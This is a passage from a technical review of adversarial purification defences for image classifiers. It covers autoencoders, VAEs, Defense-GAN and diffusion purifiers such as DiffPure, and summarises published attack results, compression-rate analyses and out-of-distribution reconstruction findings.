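Meng had found that a perturbation computed on one autoencoder rarely fooled another, and had assumed that a larger collection would be harder to fool. The first finding is compatible with the surrogate attack's success, because a perturbation computed on one autoencoder can exploit flaws specific to it, while one that must fool 32 has to exploit weaknesses they share. Autoencoders of the same design, trained on the same kind of images, evidently have many weaknesses in common.

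### A purifier that moved images away from the original

APE-GAN (Adversarial Perturbation Elimination with a generative adversarial network) casts doubt on the view that explicit denoising solves the problem. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. APE-GAN's generator is trained on images altered by one-step attacks and learns to make them look clean.

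Carlini and Wagner measured how APE-GAN changed the adversarial images that defeated it. The images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it. On average, APE-GAN had moved them farther from the originals, the opposite of what a denoiser should do.

Some of the 5.8 may be ordinary reconstruction error, since Carlini and Wagner don't report how far APE-GAN moves clean images. The 4.3 is also larger than either average length they give for the same attack, and they don't explain the difference or name the dataset. But they saw faint lines in the attacked images become more pronounced after purification, which blur alone wouldn't cause, so at least part of the increase seems to be amplification, as in the two-pixel example.

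### Making a VAE reconstruct the wrong picture

When an autoencoder feeds a classifier, a wrong label doesn't show which of the two failed. Several researchers have attacked VAEs without a classifier, trying to make the reconstruction show something other than the input.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, began by pushing the output towards a target image, which only blurred it. They had more success with the code. For an original image $x$ and a target image $x_t$, they looked for a distortion $d$ that minimises

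$$D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x+d)\,\|\,q_\phi(z|x_t)\big) + C\|d\|,$$

so that the encoder gives the distorted original nearly the same cloud of codes as the target. The decoder then does the rest. The constant $C$ sets how much distortion the attacker tolerates, and they tried 100 values of it on each of 25 pairs of images.

Tabacof and colleagues' results were partly good news for purification. Distortions of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged. They needed heavy distortion to get a reconstruction very close to the target, though by tuning $C$ by hand they found cases where the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target. Between these extremes, the output moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the distortion. VAEs were slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders. They concluded that autoencoders are much more robust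 than classifiers.

They also explained why the two look so different. A classifier's raw scores also change in proportion to the distortion, but the last step, which turns scores into probabilities, makes this gradual change look sudden.

This explanation makes the result less reassuring for a defender. An attacker can succeed without turning a picture of a 4 into a picture of a 9, because the reconstruction only has to change enough for the classifier to score another digit above 4. The reconstruction may still look like a 4 when that happens. An autoencoder whose output changes in proportion to its input passes on small changes as well as large ones.

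Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, got more dramatic results, mostly on a VAE-GAN. This is a VAE whose decoder is also trained against a second network, which is itself trained to distinguish the decoder's outputs from real images. They imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other only the codes of images. An attacker gives the sender an altered picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its code into an image of a request for money.

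Their best attack on MNIST again targeted the code. When the target was the average code of all the zeros in the training set, at least 96% of the examples of each other digit were reconstructed as zeros. Other targets were harder. With nines as the target, the attack succeeded on 97% of ones but only 28% of zeros. The perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.96, so it is hard to call them small. Carlini and Wagner needed only 1.64 to 2.04 to force a chosen label on an unprotected MNIST classifier. On photographs of house numbers, 11 of 12 examples were reconstructed as zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero.

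In a side experiment, Kos and colleagues added random noise as large as the perturbations in one of their one-step attacks, and the reconstructions didn't change significantly. An autoencoder can therefore withstand random noise and still be open to attack, as the calculation with ten stretched directions suggested.

They also attached a classifier to the encoder and attacked the classifier. This attack produced the wrong label nearly every time, but the decoder often failed to produce the digit the attacker wanted. Sending the attacked images through the VAE-GAN once before classifying them improved the classifier's accuracy by 60% on average. Purification worked here as its supporters say it does, but nobody had designed these perturbations to survive an extra pass. The attack aimed at the code survived the pass because it was designed to change the reconstruction. *Adversarial Examples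 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, treats such attacks as a warning against naively favouring generative models as defences.

### The direction an attacker looks for

*Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, by Khan and Storkey, replaces the attacker's search with a calculation. The attacker steps along the leading eigenvector of the encoder's pullback metric, which for a VAE also has to include changes in the width of the cloud of codes. Averaged over the random draw, the metric is

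$$\hat G = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma,$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the encoder's mean and standard deviation. One can also measure a step by its effect on the decoder's output instead of the code. For a deterministic encoder, the matrix is then $J_f^\top J_g^\top J_g J_f = J^\top J$, and the leading eigenvector is the perturbation that the whole round trip stretches most.

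Khan and Storkey found that a single step in the leading direction could visibly change the reconstruction while barely changing how the input looked, on images of digits, clothing and faces. They attribute this sensitivity to gaps in the code space, where training doesn't control what the decoder does.

One remedy is to multiply the KL term by a number $\beta$ greater than 1. Khan and Storkey trained VAEs on digits and clothing with 50 values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10. As $\beta$ rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and it took larger steps to spoil the reconstruction, but the reconstructions also became over-smooth.

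The linear VAE scales the perturbation and the image's own variation by the same factor. If the pixel noise $v$ stays fixed, weighting the KL term by $\beta$ has the same effect on the reconstruction as replacing $v$ with $\beta v$, so the factor becomes $1 - \beta v/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$ and $v = 1$, the VAE keeps 90% of both at $\beta = 1$, half at $\beta = 5$ and nothing at $\beta = 10$.

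The measured benefit of a high $\beta$ may also be somewhat overstated. A strong KL term pulls all codes closer together, which lowers the encoder's eigenvalues even if the decoder undoes the change. Reconstruction errors don't have this problem, but the published formula multiplies the step size by the eigenvalue, so if the experiments followed it, the same nominal step produced a shorter perturbation at high $\beta$.

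Khan and Storkey propose a cheaper remedy called mixup. They blend two training images, $x_m = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j$, blend their codes in the same proportion to get $z_m$, and add the penalty

$$\|z_m - f(x_m)\| + \|g(z_m) - x_m\|.$$

Mixup fills some of the gaps between codes, and it lowered the largest eigenvalue without much loss of sharpness. But it also trains the decoder to output images such as a blend of a 3 and a 7, which isn't a natural digit. This is a drawback for a purifier, because the learned manifold then contains unnatural images by design, and reconstruction no longer ensures a natural image even in principle. Khan and Storkey didn't test whether a classifier benefits.

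### What an exact projection would leave

Suppose a defender overcame all these difficulties and could replace every input with the nearest natural image. On-manifold perturbations would still get through.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold by building a dataset whose manifold has a known equation. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. They then attacked classifiers of these images with ordinary L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, and searched the manifold for the image nearest to each perturbed one. It was almost always the original, which means the perturbations had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A cruder test on handwritten characters gave the same result.

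This is the best direct evidence for the second step of the manifold argument, and it shows a projection undoing real attacks. But it is weaker support for purification than it looks. The search for the nearest image kept the letter and font fixed at their true values, so it couldn't land on the wrong letter. A real purifier doesn't have that information. Almost any perturbation would also be nearly at right angles to the manifold. With letter and font fixed, the manifold has six dimensions in a space of 784, so even a random perturbation has a component at right angles to it of about $\sqrt{778/784} = 99.6\%$ of its length. The attacks were also computed without taking the projection into account.

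Stutz and colleagues then attacked along the manifold. They encoded an image as $z$ and looked for a change $\zeta$ to the code that maximises the classifier's loss $L$ for the true label $y$,

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3} L\big(C(g(z+\zeta)),\, y\big),$$

where $C$ is the classifier and $g$ a decoder. For handwritten characters and clothing they had no exact decoder, so they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, which was meant to keep the true label from changing. The resulting images differed from the originals in sensible ways. An 8 lost its tail, and a pullover lost its collar.

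Such examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. They also became rarer as the classifier saw more training images, roughly in step with its error on ordinary test images. Stutz and colleagues conclude that they are generalisation errors, natural images that the classifier hasn't learned to recognise. More training data therefore helps, but it does so by improving the classifier, which a purifier cannot do.

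### Defense-GAN, a search for the nearest image

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, comes closer to an exact projection than a VAE does. It has no encoder for an attacker to fool. Given an input $x$, it starts from several random codes and uses gradient descent to find

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

where $G$ is the generator of a GAN trained on clean images. The classifier receives $G(z^*)$. If the search succeeded every time, this would be the image on the learned manifold nearest to the input. In an early adaptive test, Samangouei and colleagues traced gradients back through all the steps of the search, and the defence held up well.

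In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined Defense-GAN in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and doubted that gradients traced through its long search would help an attacker. They first looked for misclassified images on the generator's manifold, and found digits $G(z)$ that looked like the original but received a different label. Defense-GAN would fail on these digits even with a perfect search, because the search would return them unchanged.

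The real Defense-GAN did better than a perfect one would have, because its search often stopped at a slightly different image and that small error was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then built a second attack that approximated the gradient through the search, and it succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. The defence held on the other 55%, which was respectable for a purifier at the time. But much of that robustness seems, oddly, to depend on errors in the projection the defence is based on, and a better attack might reduce it.

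### When the learned manifold fills the space

Projection can also fail by barely changing the image. The decoder's manifold may be so large that the perturbed image already lies on or near it.

Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, show that VAE training can favour this outcome. Their examples use artificial data scattered around a known curve, so the correct code for a point is a single number. On one of these curves, a figure of eight, a point near the crossing could have come from either strand, and so from either of two very different codes. The true distribution over codes has two peaks there, but the encoder can output only a single Gaussian, and the VAE's objective penalises the mismatch.

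A VAE can avoid the penalty by using a longer code and assuming less noise. The extra numbers in the code then describe the scatter around the curve, and each point has one clear code again. When Yacoby and colleagues used the objective to select the code length, they got two numbers, although the correct length was one. The average loss on new data was −0.260 with two numbers and −0.127 with one (lower is better).

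This is bad for purification because a VAE that reproduces the scatter also reproduces any perturbation that looks like scatter. Yacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of points that such a VAE hardly shifts. An attacked point also "barely moves" and keeps its wrong label. A linear VAE likewise returns its input if its code is as long as the image and $v$ approaches zero.

The illustration uses two-dimensional data rather than photographs, so it doesn't show how often this happens with image VAEs. Their codes are usually far shorter than the image, which rules out the extreme case. But choosing the code length by the VAE's objective, or by how sharp the reconstructions look, doesn't favour removing perturbations and may favour keeping them.

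### Can secrecy and randomness protect the autoencoder?

Defenders often reply that real attackers seldom know what defense is in front of the classifier. That knowledge matters a great deal for some attacks. Lu and colleagues found that the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, computed without knowledge of MagNet, mostly failed on MNIST, while the surrogate version nearly always succeeded.

But an attacker's ignorance of the defence is weak protection. The surrogate attacker needed to know only the type of defence, which won't stay secret for long if the defence is widely used. Lu and colleagues' L1 attack didn't need even that, and the extra detectors that partly stopped it reduced accuracy on clean digits from 99.1% to 97.8%. Ignorance of the defence protected MagNet from one way of choosing perturbations but not another, and a defender can't control which one an attacker uses.

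MagNet picks its autoencoder at random, and a VAE can draw its code at random, which is supposed to make the pipeline harder to attack. An attacker can counter both by computing a perturbation that works on average over the draws. The surrogate attack does a version of this by summing over 32 reformers. Kos and colleagues computed their attacks on a VAE's mean code, then tested them with sampled codes. Sampling made little visible difference on most examples, and the attacks generally still succeeded.

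The VAE adds noise to the code only after the encoder has turned the perturbation into a shift of the code. If that shift is much larger than the noise, sampling hardly hides it. Diffusion purifiers instead add noise to the image itself, before any network has processed it. Adding more noise to the VAE's code would hide larger shifts but would also blur the reconstruction, as a high $\beta$ does.

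### Does the attacker at least have to work harder?

The strongest reply is that purification forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation, even if it doesn't stop the attack. Carlini and Wagner's own figures for MagNet show increases of 37% and 50%. That could matter where a perturbation must stay invisible.

An ideal projection that keeps $k$ of 784 directions, placed in front of a linear classifier with randomly oriented weights, increases the size of the perturbation an attacker needs by a factor of about $\sqrt{784/k}$. MagNet's reformer for MNIST has 588 numbers in its narrowest layer, so the expected factor is only 1.15, and the observed 1.37 is reasonable for such a wide autoencoder. A code of ten numbers would give a factor of almost 9. The attack on MagNet is therefore weak evidence about what a much narrower autoencoder could achieve.

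The known results for narrower autoencoders are discouraging, though. The ordinary VAE that Cemgil and colleagues attacked lost nearly all its accuracy on coloured digits. Kos and colleagues' VAE-GAN had a code of 50 numbers, for which the ideal factor is about 4, and perturbations with an average length of about 3 could replace one digit with another. A short code limits how many directions an attacker can use, but the encoder can offset this by stretching the remaining directions.

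Simpler defences can also achieve an increase of a third or a half. Training the classifier on noisy images, with no autoencoder, lengthened the necessary perturbation by 30% on MNIST against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner add that adversarial training lengthens it by significantly more.

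## Whether purified images return to the clean image

The most direct tests contradict the usual explanation of purification, which is that it undoes the perturbation and so brings the attacked image closer to the clean one. These tests used diffusion models, which have largely replaced VAEs as purifiers. Robust accuracy cannot test this explanation because it measures only whether the classifier still predicts the correct label under attack, not how the purifier changed the image.

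### How a diffusion model purifies an image

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images at many noise levels. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such models into a defence called DiffPure. It mixes the incoming image $x+\delta$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

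$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

and then runs the model's denoising steps from there. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation but leave enough of the picture for the model to fill in the rest. On CIFAR-10 the usual setting is 100 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.90.

Nie and colleagues wrote that the purified images match the clean ones. They also proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But their theorem about individual images is much weaker. With high probability, the distance from the purified image to the clean one is at most

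$$\|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ grows with the amount of noise and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants. The bound is smallest when $\gamma = 0$, which means adding no noise and returning the attacked image as it came. It can never fall below the perturbation's own length, as Li, Sun and colleagues point out in *ADBM* (2024).

### Purified images end up farther away

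Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 test images with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 and then purified them. Purification with DDPM, the standard sampler, increased the L2 distance to the clean image from 1.077 to 3.641 and the largest change to any pixel from 0.031 to 0.316. Structural similarity to the clean image, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

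DDPM adds fresh noise at every denoising step. Liu and Wei also tried DDIM, a sampler with deterministic denoising steps, and a version that skips the initial noising. Both did less damage but still left the images at distances of 2.810 and 3.078 from the originals. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7.

The same happens with uniform random noise, which grew from an L2 length of 1.0 to 3.6 after reconstruction. Longer noise shrank, from 4.0 to 3.8, from 8.0 to 5.3 and from 16.1 to 9.3. So the model denoises, in the strict sense of shrinking the perturbation, only when the perturbation is almost four times as long as a standard attack or longer.

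The noising step alone moves a CIFAR-10 image about 9 units from the original and wipes out fine detail, which the model then has to generate. Even an ideal diffusion model would not recover the original, because given the noisy image, its output and the clean original are two independent draws from the same distribution of plausible images. The ideal denoiser, given by Tweedie's formula, returns the average of that distribution, and its expected squared error is half the expected squared distance between two draws. If DDPM were ideal, its distance of 3.6 from the clean image would mean that this denoiser still misses by about $3.6/\sqrt2 \approx 2.6$, more than twice the length of the perturbation.

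APE-GAN, too, moved the images that defeated it farther from their originals, so diffusion models aren't the only purifiers that do this.

A weaker version of the usual explanation is that purified images, as a group, look more like clean images than attacked ones do. Liu and Wei found this to be true using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images through the features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance to the clean images fell after purification, but it doesn't track robustness. When they increased the number of denoising steps from 20 to 150 in the version without initial noising, the distance rose from 0.150 to 0.201, but robust accuracy also rose, from 3.5% to 43.0%.

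### How compression can protect a classifier

Liu and Wei's own explanation separates what the purifier does to the image from what it does to the perturbation. Write $\xi$ for all the random numbers the purifier draws. Once $\xi$ is fixed, the purifier is an ordinary function $f_\xi$. It sends the clean image $x$ to $f_\xi(x)$, which they call the anchor point and which is generally some way from $x$. The compression rate of a perturbation is

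$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x+\delta) - f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|},$$

the length of what remains of it, measured from the anchor point, relative to its original length. For a small perturbation, the Jacobian of $f_\xi$ determines this ratio. Averaging over random perturbations gives one number for each purifier.

With the random numbers fixed, purification moved perturbed versions of an image from a neighbourhood of radius 1.004 into one of radius 0.241. The final radius was 3.282 when the random numbers varied. The random numbers accounted for about 170 times as much of the variation in the output as the perturbation did.

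To see why the smaller radius protects the classifier, suppose that the classifier labels the anchor point correctly and that it takes a change of at least length $m$ to alter that label. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ arrives with length $\mathrm{CR}\cdot\epsilon$. The label is therefore safe as long as

$$\mathrm{CR}\cdot\epsilon < m,$$

however far the anchor point is from the clean image. At a rate of 0.231, an attack of size 8/255 has about the force of an attack of size 2/255. The displacement matters only if the classifier mislabels the anchor point, which does happen sometimes. Accuracy on clean images was 94.8% without purification and about 86% with it.

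Liu and Wei then attacked the purifiers with $\xi$ fixed and known to the attacker. The table lists the results on CIFAR-10 from the weakest compression to the strongest:

| Compression rate | Robust accuracy | Method | Noise steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | 0.1% | DDIM | 10 |
| 0.552 | 0.1% | DDPM | 10 |
| 0.461 | 0.6% | No initial noising | 10 |
| 0.364 | 2.2% | DDIM | 50 |
| 0.299 | 8.6% | DDPM | 50 |
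| 0.281 | 10.9% | DDIM | 100 |
| 0.248 | 18.5% | No initial noising | 50 |
| 0.241 | 15.6% | DDIM | 150 |
| 0.231 | 23.7% | DDPM | 100 |
| 0.201 | 35.3% | DDPM | 150 |
| 0.195 | 34.9% | No initial noising | 100 |
| 0.177 | 43.0% | No initial noising | 150 |

Robust accuracy rises steeply once the rate falls below about 0.3, and all three methods lie near the same S-shaped curve. The curve comes from the classifier because the threshold $m$ varies between images, with most values close to a typical one, and robust accuracy is roughly the share of images whose threshold exceeds $\mathrm{CR}\cdot\epsilon$.

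Liu and Wei measured these thresholds at the anchor points and used them to predict robust accuracy at 100 steps. They predicted 26.0% for DDPM (measured 23.7%), 40.9% without initial noising (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%). The two overestimates are expected because the rate averages over random directions, while an attacker looks for directions that shrink less.

The relation looks less reliable on ImageNet. From a compression rate of 0.147, Liu and Wei predicted 42.2% accuracy for DDPM. In a separate test with fixed random numbers, even an attack that used only approximate gradients reduced accuracy to 29.5%. The settings may differ, since accuracy on clean images was 73.6% in one and 68.5% in the other. If they are comparable, the prediction is much too high.

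The compression is strongest off the manifold. Liu and Wei show this for Gaussian data with variance $\sigma_i^2$ along direction $i$. A step of size $h$ along the gradient of the log density multiplies a displacement in that direction by $1 - h/\sigma_i^2$, so the displacement shrinks quickly in directions where the data hardly vary and barely shrinks where they vary a lot. Liu and Wei saw similar behavior in diffusion models when they followed a random perturbation through the denoising steps. It shrank quickly at first, then more slowly as the remainder aligned with the manifold.

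So part of the manifold argument survives. The purifier does suppress off-manifold perturbations, though around a displaced point, and on-manifold perturbations mostly get through.

Training a purifier to recover the clean image can still improve robustness. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on attacked images, with the clean images as targets. They proved that if the training loss reached zero, a single denoising step would recover the clean image exactly. In practice, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 47.7% against L-infinity attacks, and from 49.1% to 53.5% on average over three norms. Accuracy alone can't show whether the gain came from outputs closer to the originals or from stronger compression.

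### Should the attacker know the random numbers?

The 23.7% for DDPM applies only when the attacker knows $\xi$. When attack and test used different random numbers, Liu and Wei measured a robust accuracy of 71.9%. Averaging the attacker's gradient over 15 draws, the standard attack on a random defence, reduced it only to 59.3%. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness arises because randomness makes the best direction of attack hard to find.

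Perturbations computed under two different draws had a correlation of 0.08. A perturbation computed with averaged gradients had a correlation of 0.17 with the best perturbation for a given draw. Liu and Wei's explanation is that a perturbation works only if a large enough part of it points in the worst direction for the draw used in the test.

Estimates of DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10 had already fallen from about 70% to 46% before anyone fixed the random numbers. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64%, using AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks) with a numerical approximation to the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a shortened denoising process and got 46.84%. Li and colleagues used the full gradient, with 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step, and got 45.83%. Doubling the steps or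 the draws made no real difference. The attackers in these later tests knew everything except the random numbers, so the fall came from better attacks, not from unrealistic knowledge.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from Liu and Wei) tested purification against attackers who knew some or all of its random numbers. DDIM draws random numbers only for the initial noise, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew them. DDPM also adds noise during the denoising steps, and it kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew that noise too. If the protection came mainly from the initial noise masking the perturbation, both should have lost similar amounts of robustness when the attacker knew only that noise.

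Liu and colleagues say that such an attacker is realistic if the attacker knows the random number generator's seed. But a careful defender can keep the seed secret, and they regard randomness as a legitimate source of robustness that is worth increasing. In their preliminary tests, adding more random steps to the denoising improved robust accuracy but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *NADD*. They add much more noise in both the noising and denoising stages, partly because they expect it to mislead attackers who rely on the diffusion model's estimates. A correction then steers the output towards a ring around the attacked image that entered the purifier. The ring's outer edge keeps the content recognisable, and its inner edge keeps the output away from the attacked image.

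The reported robust accuracy on ImageNet is 44.23% under AutoAttack with perturbations of size 4/255, about two points above the previous best. AutoAttack may be too weak a test for this kind of defence. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under projected gradient descent with averaged gradients.

Hoang and colleagues take the opposite view in *PurSAMERE*, and design a purifier that has no secret randomness to lose. It searches near the incoming image for a point $x$ with a low expected reconstruction error,

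$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - D(x+\sigma\Xi)\|^2,$$

where $D$ is a denoiser and $\Xi$ is Gaussian noise. The search also requires the error to stay low when something nudges $x$ slightly, to avoid false minima caused by flaws in the network. Hoang and colleagues choose the noise samples for $\Xi$ once and let the attacker know them. They report significant gains over earlier methods against such an attacker. They concede that this kind of test "may be less practical", but argue that it gives a reliable lower bound on robust accuracy and saves the cost of averaging gradients.

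As the noise shrinks, the search tends towards a local peak of the density of natural images. If every perturbed version of an image led to the same peak, the compression rate would be zero, but that peak need not be the clean image. Diffusion models move even slightly perturbed images away from the clean originals, so Liu and Wei suspect that clean images don't lie at the peaks of the density a diffusion model learns.

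Removing randomness does not by itself make a purifier stronger. *Purify++* (2023) found that an intermediate amount of randomness gave the best robust accuracy. *FlowPure* (2025), which replaces the diffusion model with a related generative model, found that its deterministic versions were more vulnerable than its random ones to attackers with full access. It also concluded that none of the methods it tested was viable in practice against such attackers.

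Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid the choice by treating the average prediction over many purifications as the real classifier. With enough purifications, the average hardly depends on the draws, so knowing them hardly matters. They attacked two diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients, averaged over 20 draws:

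| Purifier | Purifications per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time diffusion, as in DiffPure | 1 | 89.00% | 45.69% |
| Continuous-time diffusion, as in DiffPure | 50 | 93.33% | 42.75% |
| DDPM | 1 | 85.69% | 40.20% |
| DDPM | 50 | 92.94% | 35.29% |

Averaging makes clean images easier to classify but attacked images slightly harder, presumably because it removes lucky draws along with unlucky ones. These results also bear on Liu and Wei's objection that an attack with averaged gradients targets the average classifier and therefore misses the single random one used in the test. When the defender uses the average, that mismatch disappears, and about 35% to 43% of the images still survive. Part of this survival may come from noisy gradients, since 20 draws is a small sample when different draws agree so little. But the result suggests that 23.7% is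 too low an estimate for a defender who can run many purifications.

A defense that purifies each image only once is also vulnerable to an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If an attacked image fools the classifier on 20% of draws, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$, even if the attacker doesn't know the seed. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that testing each image once understates this risk. They also argue that averaging gradients over all draws weakens the attack, so they concentrate on the draws that are easiest to exploit.

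In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reject the claim that diffusion models project attacked images onto the natural data manifold. They prove that a gradient-based attack in effect targets the diffusion model itself, making its outputs follow an adversarial distribution. They find that the defence fails once they account for randomness and repeated submissions.

Attackers without gradients do much worse. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on photographs of house numbers against three attacks that only query the system and one computed on the classifier alone. DiffPure's robust accuracy averaged 92.20%, close to its 93.93% on clean images. The best adversarially trained classifier averaged 81.38%.

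Fixing the random numbers is therefore a good way to measure how much a purifier compresses perturbations, but a poor way to estimate how often a real attack would succeed. The success rate depends on whether the attacker can retry and whether the defender averages over several random draws. If the real system allows repeated attempts, a test that gives the attacker one attempt against one secret draw overstates the defence's robustness.

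### What carries over to VAEs

A VAE's output error likewise consists of the displacement of the clean image and what remains of the perturbation. In the linear VAE with a ten-number code and 784 pixels, random perturbations shrink to about 0.11 of their length, a lower rate than any in Liu and Wei's table. A VAE may therefore protect a classifier even if its blur moves every image farther from the original.

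The average compression rate is less reliable for VAEs, however. Diffusion training adds noise in every direction and penalises the network for failing to remove it, whereas training a VAE on clean images leaves many off-manifold directions almost unconstrained. The autoencoder may amplify perturbations in a few of these directions. An average over random noise can miss this, but an attacker can exploit it. Evaluating a VAE therefore requires measuring the rate in the worst directions as well as random ones.

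The protection from randomness probably carries over to VAEs much less, because a VAE adds noise only to the code, and sampling the code seldom stopped the attacks by Kos and colleagues. If the defender decodes the mean code, the process has no randomness, so there is no dispute over what the attacker may know about it. In that case, the diffusion results with fixed random numbers are the fairer comparison.

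The long chain of denoising steps may matter less than expected. With DDIM, Li and colleagues found almost the same robust accuracy for one denoising step as for 100 (41.41% and 41.21%), and accuracy on clean images fell by less than two points. Adding noise and then removing it in one step is much like a single pass through a denoising autoencoder. This suggests that a one-pass network trained to remove noise can usefully compress perturbations, but it isn't evidence that a VAE trained only on clean images can.

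Liu and Wei tested only diffusion models that work directly on pixels and left those that work on an autoencoder's codes to future research, so applying their findings to VAEs is an inference. The similarity scores that Kuzina and colleagues reported for VAEs compare the reconstructions of clean and attacked images, so they are closer to a measure of compression than of return to the original. A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could attack a VAE and its classifier together, then measure how far the reconstruction of the attacked image is from the clean image and from the clean image's own reconstruction.

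## Reconstruction error on plain and other unusual images

Reconstruction that removes perturbations also removes parts of clean images, and images unlike the training data lose the most. Suppose an autoencoder projects orthogonally onto a learned subspace, and a plain image differs from the average training image by a vector of length 10, with a fifth of its squared length inside the subspace. The projection discards the rest, a component of length $\sqrt{80} \approx 8.9$, along with a perturbation of length 1 that lies outside the subspace. Reconstruction therefore increases the attacked image's distance from the clean image from 1 to 8.9.

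The autoencoder receives only the sum $x+\delta$, so it cannot distinguish an unusual image from a perturbed one. A component outside the subspace may be a perturbation or a real feature of the image, and the projection discards it in both cases.

A wider subspace keeps more of an unusual image but also more of a perturbation. The trade-off is worst for an image whose squared length is spread evenly over all 784 directions of an MNIST-sized picture. If such an image has length 10, the projection has to keep 777 of the directions for the lost part to have length less than 1. A random perturbation then keeps 99.6% of its length.

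Plain images are much easier to reproduce. After centring, every plain grey image is a combination of two pictures, a uniform one and the average training image, so two extra directions are enough to reproduce them all exactly. Adding these to a ten-number code raises the surviving length of a random perturbation only from 0.113 to 0.124, although an attacker could then also brighten or darken the whole image. But a VAE trained on clean images learns such directions only if its training images vary along them. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness, while digits on a black background hardly do.

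A VAE can therefore fail on unfamiliar images either by replacing them with something like its training images or by copying them so well that it removes little of the adversarial perturbation.

### Digits that come out as clothes

Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, trained a VAE with a 20-number code on Fashion-MNIST and then gave it handwritten digits. The reconstructions looked like clothing, and no classifier placed after the VAE could recover the digits from them. By the standard of the manifold argument, this is still a success, because the output resembles the training data.

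This failure is easy to notice because the output is far from the input. Yong and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well different scores separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a worse score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. They trained and scored some VAEs with a fixed-variance Gaussian decoder, which amounts to ranking images by squared reconstruction error, and others with a Bernoulli decoder, which treats each pixel's brightness as a probability.

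| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Squared error | Bernoulli likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.987 | 0.393 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.045 | 0.604 |

Squared error works almost perfectly in three of the four cases. It fails in the fourth, where an AUROC of 0.045 means that the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed the unfamiliar house number better than the familiar photograph in about 95% of pairs.

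### When the VAE copies what it has never seen

Yong and colleagues saw that the reconstructed house numbers closely resembled the inputs. They suggest that the models had learned to copy images instead of learning what the training images had in common.

The clothing VAE encodes each image's 784 pixel values as 20 numbers (2.6%), and the CIFAR-10 VAE encodes 3,072 values as 100 numbers (3.3%). The two compress about equally, so code length alone doesn't explain why one VAE replaced its inputs and the other copied them. The variety of the training images and the simplicity of the unfamiliar ones probably matter more. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles against all kinds of backgrounds, and a VAE that can reconstruct these needs features that also suit many other pictures. Images of house numbers have large smooth areas and few details. A VAE trained on house numbers did badly on CIFAR-10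 photographs, as one would expect if complexity matters more than familiarity.

Code length still seems to have some effect. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, also trained a VAE on clothing, with 100 numbers in the code instead of 20, and it reconstructed digits surprisingly well. The networks differed in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that code length made the difference. But it does show that knowing a VAE was trained on clothing is not enough to predict how well it will reconstruct digits.

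This copying is a drawback for purification because a VAE whose learned manifold is too large may leave a perturbed image almost unchanged, as in the examples by Yacoby and colleagues.

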